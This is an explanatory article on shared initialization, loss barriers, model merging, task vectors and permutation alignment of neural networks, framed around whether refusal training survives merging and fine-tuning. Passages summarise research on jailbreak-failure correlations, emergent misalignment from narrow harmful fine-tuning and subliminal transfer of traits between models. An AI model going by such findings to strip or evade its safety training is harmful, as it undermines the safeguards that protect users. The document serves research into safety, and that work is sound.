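# Shared initialization, model merging and the transfer of safety between related models

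## What do models trained from one checkpoint share?

Two neural networks have a shared initialization when their training started from the same weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. This is normal among language models because training one from scratch is so expensive that most developers take an existing model and train it further. Many models with quite different purposes come from the same original model.

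Engineers can often average the weights of models trained from the same checkpoint and get a working model, or take the change that training made to one model's weights and add it to another's. Unrelated networks usually stop working when combined in these ways. A model can even acquire the traits of another model from the same checkpoint through training data unrelated to those traits. Safety training also changes only the weights, so any of these operations might preserve, weaken or spread its effects.

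### From random weights to an assistant

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. A language model has millions or billions of them. For a given architecture, the weights fully specify the model, so each model can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per weight. Training moves this point in steps. At each step, a loss function measures how badly the model predicts, and the training algorithm shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while one given 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during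 training.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the long first stage, used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. It was followed by training on 100 billion tokens of selected material and then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, called an instruct model, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the version with 32 billion weights, the base stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors and post-training took about nine days, which largely explains why people reuse base models. The Olmo developers reused their own 7-billion-weight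 base for three lines of post-training: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning with no supervised stage before it (*Represented but misread*, 2026).

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and learns only a small correction to some of the matrices. Each correction is the product of one tall, thin matrix and one short, wide one. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix therefore needs only 131,072 numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. The file that holds these corrections is called a LoRA adapter, and anyone with the right base model can load or remove it.

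Distillation also produces new models from old ones, but it does so by training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. These can be text the teacher generated or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A typical recipe includes safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference tuning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used this recipe on 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The usual measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, which many papers call the attack success rate (ASR). Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can also cause broad harmful behaviour, far outside the subject of that data, which is called emergent misalignment.

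### Three things called shared initialization

The phrase covers at least three situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

In the first case, two training runs start from the same random numbers and share nothing else. This gives the finished models less in common than it might seem. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random weights but with the training examples in a different order. For all but the smallest network, blends of the two finished models did no better than random guessing.

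In the second case, the runs also share the early part of training and branch later. For the same image classifiers, sharing the first 1.5% to 20% of training, depending on the network, was enough for the blends to work.

In the third situation, both models start from the same finished pretrained checkpoint and differ only in their fine-tuning. Most of the evidence about safety concerns this situation, because the usual experiment is to fine-tune, merge or edit a released base or instruct model.

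Chang and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much the distinction matters for refusals. They took base models of 1 billion weights, pretrained on 25 different data mixtures with three random seeds each, and safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. Then they recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get round a refusal) and correlated these profiles between models. Two models built on the same pretrained checkpoint correlated at 0.984. Two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, not far above the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

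The random starting weights don't seem to account for any of this gap. Models from one checkpoint are similar because they share a trained run, and repeating a run from the same seed produces much less similarity. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, so only hardware, software and tiny numerical differences could make the results differ. The correlation was 0.844, much nearer to the figure for separate runs than to the one for a shared checkpoint. Sharing the starting weights but not the data order had no effect they could detect (0.822, against 0.823 for pairs that shared neither).

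These results come from small models, and the reruns involve only a handful of base models. The correlations also concern which requests a model fails to refuse, not how often it fails. The failure rate depended more on the data mixture, which explained about half of the variance between models, than on the particular pretraining run, which explained about a third.

Starting from similar checkpoints is not equivalent to starting from the same one. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed six branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the data of a final window. The six refused at about the same rate after supervised fine-tuning but diverged after preference tuning, when the branch with safety data in its final window refused significantly more than four of the other five. So a difference in late pretraining data may not show up in behavior until a later stage of post-training.

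Published descriptions of models' starting weights are not always reliable. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had to train replacements for a public set of models after they found that the models, released as having different random starting weights, did not have them.

### Deltas, straight lines and barriers

The delta of a fine-tuned model, which many papers call a task vector, is its weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. If each model is a point in weight space, the delta is an arrow from the old point to the new one, and its direction depends on what the model learned. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one small language model many times on each of 12 datasets. Grouping the resulting models by the direction of their deltas alone matched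 them to the right dataset with 98% accuracy. This relied on a common starting model; without one, models trained on the same dataset were no longer close together.

To compare two models *A* and *B* of the same architecture, researchers often walk along the straight line between them. The model at position *t* has the weights

(1 − *t*)*A* + *tB*, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

The point at *t* = 0 is *A*, the point at *t* = 1 is *B*, and the point at *t* = 0.5 is their average. Every point on the line is a complete network that one can run and test. The loss barrier is the highest loss anywhere on the line minus the average loss of the two ends. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition.

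Suppose *A* has a loss of 2.0, *B* has a loss of 2.2, and the loss climbs to 3.0 halfway between them. The average of the ends is 2.1, so the barrier is 0.9. This means the probability that the network typically gives to the correct next token falls from about 12% to about 5%. If the loss instead rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.2, the highest point is *B* itself, and the formula still returns 0.1 because the ends are unequal. Kiss and colleagues therefore apply the formula to models with nearly equal losses. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtract the loss at the worse end instead of the average, which would give 0.8 and 0 for these two cases. Barrier heights from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

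When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity. Researchers usually picture both models as lying in one basin, a connected region of weight space where the loss stays low. But winding low-loss paths have been found even between networks that share no training, so *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) defines a basin more strictly, requiring that straight lines between its points mostly stay inside it. Straight low-loss paths are much rarer than winding ones. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they typically require either shared early training or rearranging one model's weights to match the other's.

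A barrier is always measured for a particular loss on particular data. Refusals make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so an average of two models could predict text as well as either parent and still answer requests that both parents refuse. A low barrier on ordinary text therefore suggests that the averaged model is generally competent, but assessing its safety requires measuring its harmful-response rate as well.

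### Mutual legibility

Two models are mutually legible when the weights, weight changes, internal directions or outputs of one have a usable meaning in the other without translation. This property has three forms and varies in degree.

First, models trained from one checkpoint have weights that can be averaged. Merging means making one model by averaging or adding the weights or deltas of several, and developers do it routinely. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran one of the later base-training stages of their 32-billion-weight model twice in parallel and merged the results. Averaging makes sense only if each weight has roughly the same function in every model being merged, and starting from a common checkpoint tends to preserve those functions.

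The second is that deltas can be added. If fine-tuning turned *A* into *B*, an engineer can compute the delta *B* − *A* and add it to a third model *C*, giving *C* + *s*(*B* − *A*), where *s* sets the strength. A negative *s* subtracts the change. Unlike averaging, this requires the change to produce the same effect from a new starting point, in a model that may not have been trained on the data behind the delta.

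The third is that internal directions or outputs keep their meaning from one model to another. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long vector of numbers called activations. A steering direction is a vector in that space whose strength tracks or changes a behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds such directions by running a base model and its fine-tuned version on identical prompts and averaging the differences in their activations at each layer. This comparison assumes that the two models use the same internal coordinates.

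Models trained from one checkpoint largely share the internal directions associated with particular behaviors. Chang and colleagues extracted a direction associated with refusal from each of twelve models. For pairs built on the same base, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, where 1 means identical. For pairs from different pretraining runs, it was −0.02, which is what two random directions would give. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports a similar mismatch between small transformers trained separately. Their internal coordinates appear to differ by a random rotation, and directions from one model are of little use in another unless researchers first estimate that rotation and undo it. Even between related models, the match is partial. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors for mathematical reasoning taken from an instruct or mathematics-tuned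 relative gave base models between 28% and 74% of the gain they got from their own vectors.

Transfer through outputs requires the least similarity between models. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Tang and colleagues found the strongest effect with number sequences when teacher and student came from the same model, but some transfer also occurred between different architectures, whose weights cannot be averaged. Showing one of the three forms of legibility for a pair of models therefore does not establish the others.

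### A family of five

A small invented family makes the operations concrete. The last column follows a single weight through it.

| Model | How it arises | One weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | pretraining from random weights | 1.00 |
| Instruct | post-training of Base, including refusal training | 1.40 |
| Medical | fine-tuning of Instruct on medical questions | 1.50 |
| Code | fine-tuning of Instruct on programming | 1.20 |
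| Merge | average of Medical and Code | 1.35 |

This weight rises by 0.40 from Base to Instruct, partly because of refusal training. Medical then adds 0.10 to the Instruct value, while Code subtracts 0.20. Merge equals Instruct plus half of each of those two changes: 1.40 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 1.35. In theory, then, Merge keeps all of the refusal training and only half of any change that Medical or Code made to it. If Code had been trained directly from Base, with the same change of −0.20, its weight would be 0.80 and the average would be 1.15, so Merge would keep only half of the step from Base to Instruct. It therefore matters a great deal whether the last common ancestor of two fine-tunes comes before or after refusal training.

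This arithmetic holds exactly for weights but only loosely for behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Applying half of a weight change may not produce half of its effect.

A released model's documentation can also misidentify the weights it was trained from. Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce a released Olmo 2 model from the base weights named in its documentation. Their version was 4,955 away from the official one in weight space, although two of their own runs were only 43 apart. The official model turned out to descend from a different branch of the same project, and when they started from that branch, their version came within 16 of the official one.

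Anyone who builds on such a family faces two practical questions. Does the safety that Instruct acquired survive in Medical, Code and Merge, after operations that nobody designed with safety in mind? And can a developer deliberately transfer it to a related model that has lost it, or to the next version of Base, by adding a delta or editing the weights directly in some other way?

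## Why can related models be averaged?

Whether two models can be averaged depends on the loss barrier between them. Much of the early evidence about barriers came from networks with no shared training, which turned out to be connected, but in a way that doesn't help with averaging.

### Curved paths between unrelated networks

In 2018 two groups independently found that separately trained networks are less isolated from each other than they seem. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Along the straight line between two trained networks' weights, the error rose to between 66% and 90%, depending on the architecture, compared with 90% for random guessing.

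They then put a bend in the line, at a third set of weights θ, and trained only θ. At each step they picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there and adjusted θ to lower it. A single bend was enough to keep the loss and the test error nearly constant along the whole path. This property is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a well-trained solution.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same result with a method from molecular simulation, which treats the path as a chain of models and moves each one sideways, towards lower loss. For deep networks, test error along the path rose above that of the endpoints by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100. They attribute this to spare capacity. If one weight changes slightly, the many others can adjust to make up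 for it, and repeating this can turn one network into a quite different one without passing through a bad model. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found whole low-loss volumes, not just curves, joining many independent solutions.

None of this makes averaging possible. The average of *A* and *B* is one particular point, the middle of the straight line, and the curve avoids it. One of the curves that Garipov and colleagues used has the formula

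(1 − *t*)²*A* + 2*t*(1 − *t*)θ + *t*²*B*.

Halfway along, at *t* = 0.5, this is ¼*A* + ½θ + ¼*B*. Half of the model comes from θ, which has to be found by training. In the method of Draxler and colleagues, finding a path takes about as much computation as training the network again. The plain average of *A* and *B* skips this training, and it fails partly because two networks can hold equivalent neurons in a different order, so averaging mixes weights with unrelated functions.

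*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the curved paths to newer kinds of model. It reports low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match pictures to captions. Its algorithm repeatedly moves some layers a short distance towards the other model, rescales them and then retrains. These paths have the same limitation as the earlier ones, because the points on them are also products of training.

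Zhang, Kim and colleagues (*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, 2026) studied GPT-2, a small language model, pretrained with two different optimizers (the rules that turn the slope of the loss into a change of weights). They found a low-loss path between separate runs, but the straight line between them had a substantial barrier even when both runs used the same optimizer. They also constructed a tiny network for which two common optimizers, AdamW and Muon, reach perfect solutions with no zero-loss path between them, even a curved one. But they proved that for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions consistent with a single optimizer form one connected set. So even connection by a curved path, which is weaker than connection by a straight line, depends on the size of the network and how it is trained.

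### Copying a network partway through training

Since independent networks can't be averaged, the question becomes how much training two networks must share. Frankle and colleagues answered it for image classifiers with an experiment that is easy to describe:

1. Train a network from random weights for *k* steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each its own random order of examples and its own random distortions of the images.
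4. Measure the barrier between the finished copies, using 30 evenly spaced blends.
5. Repeat with other values of *k*.

They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, averaged the results over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders, and treated anything below 2% as no barrier. At *k* = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. The barrier shrank as *k* grew, and it eventually vanished on the test images in every network. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

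| Network | Images | Point of copying from which the barrier is gone |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 0 steps |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs (20%) |

The barrier between two copies depends on the state of the network at the moment of copying, and doesn't seem to depend on how much training time is left. Copies made later would normally have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run, however late the copying, and restarted the schedule of step sizes. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

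When Frankle and colleagues measured the larger networks' error on the training images instead of the test images, the barrier took longer to disappear for ResNet-50 and never disappeared for Inception-v3 within the range they tried. Whether two networks are in "the same basin" therefore depends partly on the data used to measure error.

A network with random starting weights can probably end up in any of several basins, and a fairly short period of early training seems to determine which one. After that, the order of the examples can still change where in the basin the network stops, but it no longer moves the network to another basin.

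*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) shows how sensitive networks are to small changes early in training. In the experiment of Frankle and colleagues, the two copies see different data at every step, so it is hard to tell whether they diverge because of these repeated differences or because of training itself. Kwok and colleagues instead trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with all randomness fixed, and added a small disturbance once to the weights of one copy. Disturbing a single weight early in training reliably led to finished networks with a barrier between them, but the same disturbance later in training did not. Wider or shallower networks, and a more gradual increase in step size at the start, reduced this sensitivity without removing it.

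Early training amplifies almost any difference, which probably explains why Chang and colleagues could not closely reproduce a model's refusal failures by repeating its pretraining run.

### Starting from a finished pretrained model

A pretrained model is long past this sensitive period, so one would expect no barrier between its fine-tuned versions. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a classifier pretrained on ImageNet twice on each of several new tasks, including ordinary photographs, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned versions, and some blends did slightly better than either version alone. Pairs trained from scratch on the same tasks had clear barriers, even when they started from identical random weights.

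Closeness in weight space alone doesn't explain the difference. On photographs, two fine-tuned models ended 193 apart and two models trained from scratch ended 815 apart. On chest X-rays the two distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, but the barrier still appeared only between the models trained from scratch.

If a model in the middle of the line is sometimes better than those at the ends, it makes sense to average weights deliberately. Developers usually fine-tune many versions of a model with different settings, keep the best and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the versions' weights. A uniform soup averages every version. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate version and tries adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's accuracy on held-out data does not fall.

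CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, was fine-tuned 72 times on ImageNet. The "altered images" column gives the average over five test sets whose images, such as sketches, differ in kind from the training images.

| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
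| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

The uniform soup is stronger evidence about whether the models share a basin, even though it scores lower on ImageNet. It averaged the weights of 72 models, with no selection, and came within half a point of the best one. If the models had been in unrelated basins, the average should have been useless.

The greedy soup leaves out models that don't average well with the rest, so its success shows only that some related models are compatible. It kept 5 of the 72 models. From 58 fine-tuned versions of a much larger image model it kept 14, and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the best single version chosen on held-out data. Wortsman and colleagues did find barriers between some models, mostly those fine-tuned with high learning rates (large steps). The gains on text were also smaller. For BERT, an early language model used mainly for classification,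 the greedy soup gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two datasets and nothing on two others.

Gueta and colleagues give the most favourable evidence for language models. They took fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, and sampled random weighted averages of several models, so the test covered the whole region between them, not only the lines joining pairs. For models fine-tuned on one dataset of sentence pairs, the averaged models had a lower loss than the fine-tuned ones in 88% of comparisons. The figure was 97% for models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task, and 90% for a mixture of tasks. Moving past a fine-tuned model, away from the others, soon gave bad models. Gueta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to stop near the edge of a flat-bottomed region with steep sides, and that better models often lie further in.

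The test was lenient in one respect. The researchers replaced each blend's final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer, with a newly trained one. A blend therefore passed if its representation was still usable. Models averaged in practice don't get this help unless the developer also retrains the final layer.

### What the shape of a bowl explains

Why should an average beat the models that went into it? Near a minimum *w*\*, a smooth loss is shaped roughly like a bowl:

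*L*(*w*) = *L*\* + ½(*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ*H*(*w* − *w*\*).

Here *L*\* is the loss at the bottom, and the matrix *H* records how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. At a minimum it doesn't curve downwards in any. Putting the average of *A* and *B* into this formula and multiplying out gives

*L*((*A* + *B*)/2) = ½*L*(*A*) + ½*L*(*B*) − ⅛(*A* − *B*)ᵀ*H*(*A* − *B*).

The term after the minus sign is zero or positive, so the averaged model's loss is never higher than the mean of the two losses. If *A* and *B* are equally good, their average is at least as good as either. A function with this property along every line is called convex, and a convex loss has no barriers.

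A model with one weight illustrates what the formula does and doesn't guarantee. Let the loss be 2 + (*w* − 3)². The models *w* = 2 and *w* = 5 have losses of 3 and 6. Their average, *w* = 3.5, has a lower loss than either, 2.25, because they lie on opposite sides of the minimum and their errors partly cancel. The models *w* = 4 and *w* = 5 also have losses of 3 and 6, but they lie on the same side of the minimum. Their average, *w* = 4.5, has a loss of 4.25, which is lower than the mean of the two losses, 4.5, but higher than the better model's loss of 3.

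More of the error cancels as more models are averaged. If each of *n* models misses the minimum by an independent random error centred on zero, their average has 1/*n* of the expected excess loss of a single model. This fits the picture of fine-tuned models stopping around the edge of a low-loss region, with lower loss in the middle. Real fine-tunes of one checkpoint presumably share some of their error, which averaging can't remove.

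The bowl also suggests why models trained for different tasks can be combined. Suppose *A* is at the minimum for its own task, and *B*, trained on something else, has an excess loss of 0.8 on that task. Their average is half as far from the minimum as *B* is. Since the loss grows with the square of the distance, the average's excess loss is a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2. On each task, the average is worse than the model trained for it, but by much less than half of the gap between the two models.

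Convexity doesn't account for everything, as an analysis by Wortsman and colleagues shows. They compared a soup with an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their outputs, and which usually beats its members at the price of running them all. Leaving out a calibration factor, their approximation is

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½*t*(1 − *t*)(*V* − *C*).

*C* is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models, so a more sharply curved bowl favours the soup. *V* measures how much the two models' output scores differ, weighted by the soup's own predictions, and it always favours the ensemble. *V* is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. A good soup thus performs roughly like an ensemble but requires running only one model, provided that the loss is bowl-shaped and the predictions nearly agree or are confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences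 well once Wortsman and colleagues excluded the models trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the starting checkpoint.

The quadratic argument explains why averaging helps models that already share a basin, but it assumes that they do. The formula describes the loss only near one minimum. If *B* lies in a different basin, with a ridge in between, an expansion around the minimum near *A* doesn't describe the loss at *B*. Whether two fine-tunes of one checkpoint end up in the same basin has to be measured, and the measurements don't all agree.

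### Fine-tunes in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) give the clearest counterexample in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They examined BERT models that started from the same pretrained checkpoint. For each task, training differed only in the random seed. In one task, MNLI, the model judges whether a first sentence implies a second. For every pair of models, they computed a "convexity gap", the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between the two, and used these gaps to sort the models into clusters.

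The MNLI models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each and high barriers between them. The smaller cluster contained twelve models. Mean accuracy on ordinary test questions was similar, at 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller. The clusters differed much more on a diagnostic set of trick questions, in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it (for example, "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog"). The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on these questions and the smaller one 9.6%. Models in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one make some use of syntax.

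Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed two clusters, though the clusters' scores on the diagnostic set differed only slightly (0.436 against 0.424 on a combined measure of accuracy). Of the 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one stood apart from the rest and generalised better.

Juneja and colleagues considered several other explanations for the clusters. In the duplicate-question task, more training did not bring the groups together. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, and the models that moved between clusters were near the boundary. They also checked whether the two groups had the same neurons in a different order, but a search within BERT's attention heads found no reordering that improved the match. The width of each model's own minimum was not a good predictor of how it would generalise.

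They also found that the lines between pairs of models can be a misleading guide to averaging three. In the plane through three models from the same cluster, there was a smaller barrier in the middle, even where the edges of the triangle were comparatively good. Testing every pair is therefore not a substitute for testing the merged model.

Gueta and colleagues note that this conflicts with their finding of a single region for each dataset. Two differences between the studies, the pretrained model and the treatment of the final layer, probably explain much of the conflict. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, the model that Gueta and colleagues used, the clear clusters disappeared, although barriers of similar size remained. A BERT classifier also needs a new final layer for each task, and for MNLI each run started this layer from different random weights, so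 the models didn't share all of their initialization. When Juneja and colleagues trained this layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tuned everything, the barriers became much smaller and the strong clustering went away. Gueta and colleagues fitted a new final layer to every blend, which would hide any mismatch in that layer.

The new output layer can't be the whole explanation, because the outlier model in the grammar task apparently came from runs that differed only in data order. Present-day assistants normally avoid divergence from a new output layer, because fine-tuning a language model to write answers keeps the layer it already has.

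The results on stability are more mixed. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and additional pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models. So a longer-trained base model is not necessarily a safer starting point for merging. Any fine-tune will also leave its basin if pushed hard enough, and large learning rates are the best-documented cause.

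Models trained from the same checkpoint are likely, but not guaranteed, to end up in the same basin. The split between the MNLI models was clear on the trick questions but barely visible on ordinary test questions, which is a reason not to judge a merged model's safety by ordinary questions.

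## Can models with different starting weights be aligned?

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails, partly for a superficial reason. Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, and two training runs are very unlikely to arrive at the same setting. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why this ruins the average and how to fix it.

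### Two units in a different order

Network *A* takes a single number *x* and has two hidden units, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, −3). Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is therefore

*A*(*x*) = 2·ReLU(*x*) − 3·ReLU(−*x*).

When *x* = 2, only the first unit is active and the output is 4. When *x* = −2, only the second unit is active and the output is −6.

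Network *B* is *A* with its two units swapped, so its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−3, 2). It gives the same output as *A* for every *x*, because the output is a sum and the order of the terms doesn't matter. But the average of the two networks has input weights (0, 0) and output weights (−0.5, −0.5). Its hidden units receive zero for every *x*, so it always outputs zero. Swapping *B*'s units back before averaging turns *B* into *A*, so the average is also *A*.

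A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its function the same. Reordering units is the best-known kind. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible orders at about 10^3498 for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Chance events in training determine which order a run ends up with.

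ReLU networks have a second kind of symmetry. Multiplying a unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. After this rescaling, the first unit of *A* has weights 10 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 2. Averaging the two versions gives 5.5 and 1.1, whose product is 6.05, so the averaged unit responds about three times as strongly as either original.

### Matching units layer by layer

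In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that trained networks differ essentially only in the order of their units. As Ainsworth and colleagues state the conjecture, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method) finds belong to a set whose members can have their units reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. If so, the many basins of the loss are largely copies of one basin with the units reordered.

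Git Re-Basin made this testable by providing fast ways to find a good order. Reordering units is a form of re-basin alignment, which means rewriting one model's weights to line up with another's without changing what the model computes. The simplest of the three methods, weight matching, looks for the order of *B*'s units that brings *B*'s weights closest to *A*'s. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of *B*'s weights, so this order also gives the largest dot product between the two sets of weights (the sum of the products of corresponding weights).

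In the two-unit example, each possible pairing of units gets a score. The brackets give a unit's input and output weights.

| | *B*, unit 1 (−1, −3) | *B*, unit 2 (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, unit 1 (1, 2) | −7 | 5 |
| *A*, unit 2 (−1, −3) | 10 | −7 |

Weight matching chooses one entry from each row and each column to make the total as large as possible. This is the assignment problem, also used to allocate workers to jobs, and fast algorithms can solve it exactly. Keeping the existing order gives a total of −14 and swapping back gives 15, so weight matching undoes the swap.

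A deeper network is harder because the score of a pairing in one layer depends on the order of the units in the layers on either side. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers, finding the best order for all of them at once is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method instead improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with *B*'s units in their existing order.
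2. Pick a hidden layer, hold the others fixed, and score every pairing of its units by their incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that layer and reorder its units.
4. Go through the layers in random order, again and again, until nothing changes.

The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best order of units. It typically takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no data. Activation matching, the second method, runs both networks on the same examples and pairs the units that respond similarly. The third method trains the order to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results but needed far more computation.

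All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained separately on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it for wide versions of ResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the barrier shrank by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two networks trained on differently skewed halves of CIFAR-100. The merged network had a lower loss on the combined data than either original network, but not higher accuracy, and it performed worse than a network trained on all the data.

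### Width, normalization and early training

The successes came from unusually wide networks. Kiss and colleagues note that the original demonstration needed layers 16 to 32 times as wide as the standard ones, and in their own experiments large barriers remained at one or two times the standard width. In wider layers, each unit may have a closer counterpart in the other network. The failure in narrow networks could also mean that the algorithm fails to find good orderings of the units, or that symmetries other than reordering matter more there.

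Normalization is another condition. The wide networks used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations while the network runs. Without rescaling, averaging weakens the signal whenever the match is imperfect. If two units' signals vary equally and have a correlation of 0.4, their average has 70% of the variance of either, and such losses can build up from layer to layer. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), Keller Jordan and colleagues showed that this loss of variance can persist after alignment. They proposed a repair that renormalizes the averaged network's activations, and used it to extend the results to networks with other types of normalization or none.

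Weight matching also fails on networks that have had little training. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) traced this failure to the algorithm rather than the networks. For pairs of image classifiers trained for 150 epochs, weight matching found no good order before about epoch 80. But the order it found at the end of training worked at every earlier epoch, cutting an error barrier of around 70% to between 3% and 8%. The method seems to depend on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting weights at random harmed the matching, but deleting the smallest weights did not.

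In the same experiments, Sharma and colleagues branched further runs off two separately trained parents at various points in each parent's training. The order computed to align the two parents also aligned the branches, provided each branch started late enough (around epoch 5) to share its parent's basin. One alignment may therefore work for a whole family of related models, at least among image classifiers.

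None of these failures refutes the conjecture, because there are so many possible orders that the searches could have missed a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. The pair falls outside the conjecture because ordinary training didn't produce it, but it shows that whether solutions can be connected depends on which ones training finds, as well as on the architecture.

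### Aligning a pair and aligning a set

Averaging three or more models requires a stronger condition than averaging two. If one reordering of *B* lines it up with *A* and a different reordering lines it up with *C*, each pair can be averaged, but there may be no single version of *B* that fits both. Sharma and colleagues call the pairwise property weak linear connectivity. The strong property requires one fixed reordering of each network that gives every pair in the set a low barrier. They point out that people often quote the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues in its weak form, although the formal statement implies the strong one under a mild extra assumption.

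To test the strong property, they trained three networks independently, aligned *A* and *B* separately to *C*, and measured the barrier between the aligned *A* and *B*. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when they aligned *A* and *B* directly to each other. So there is good evidence that pairs of wide networks can be aligned, but only weak evidence that whole sets can. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint mostly avoid this problem because they all inherit the same neuron order.

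If arbitrary order is really the obstacle, removing the arbitrariness in advance should let separate runs connect without any alignment. Researchers have tried this by replacing each weight matrix *W* with

*F* + *D* ⊙ *W*,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *F* and *D* are fixed numbers, identical in every run, and only *W* starts at random and changes in training. The fixed part makes the units of a layer unequal, so that a given feature tends to end up in the same unit each time.

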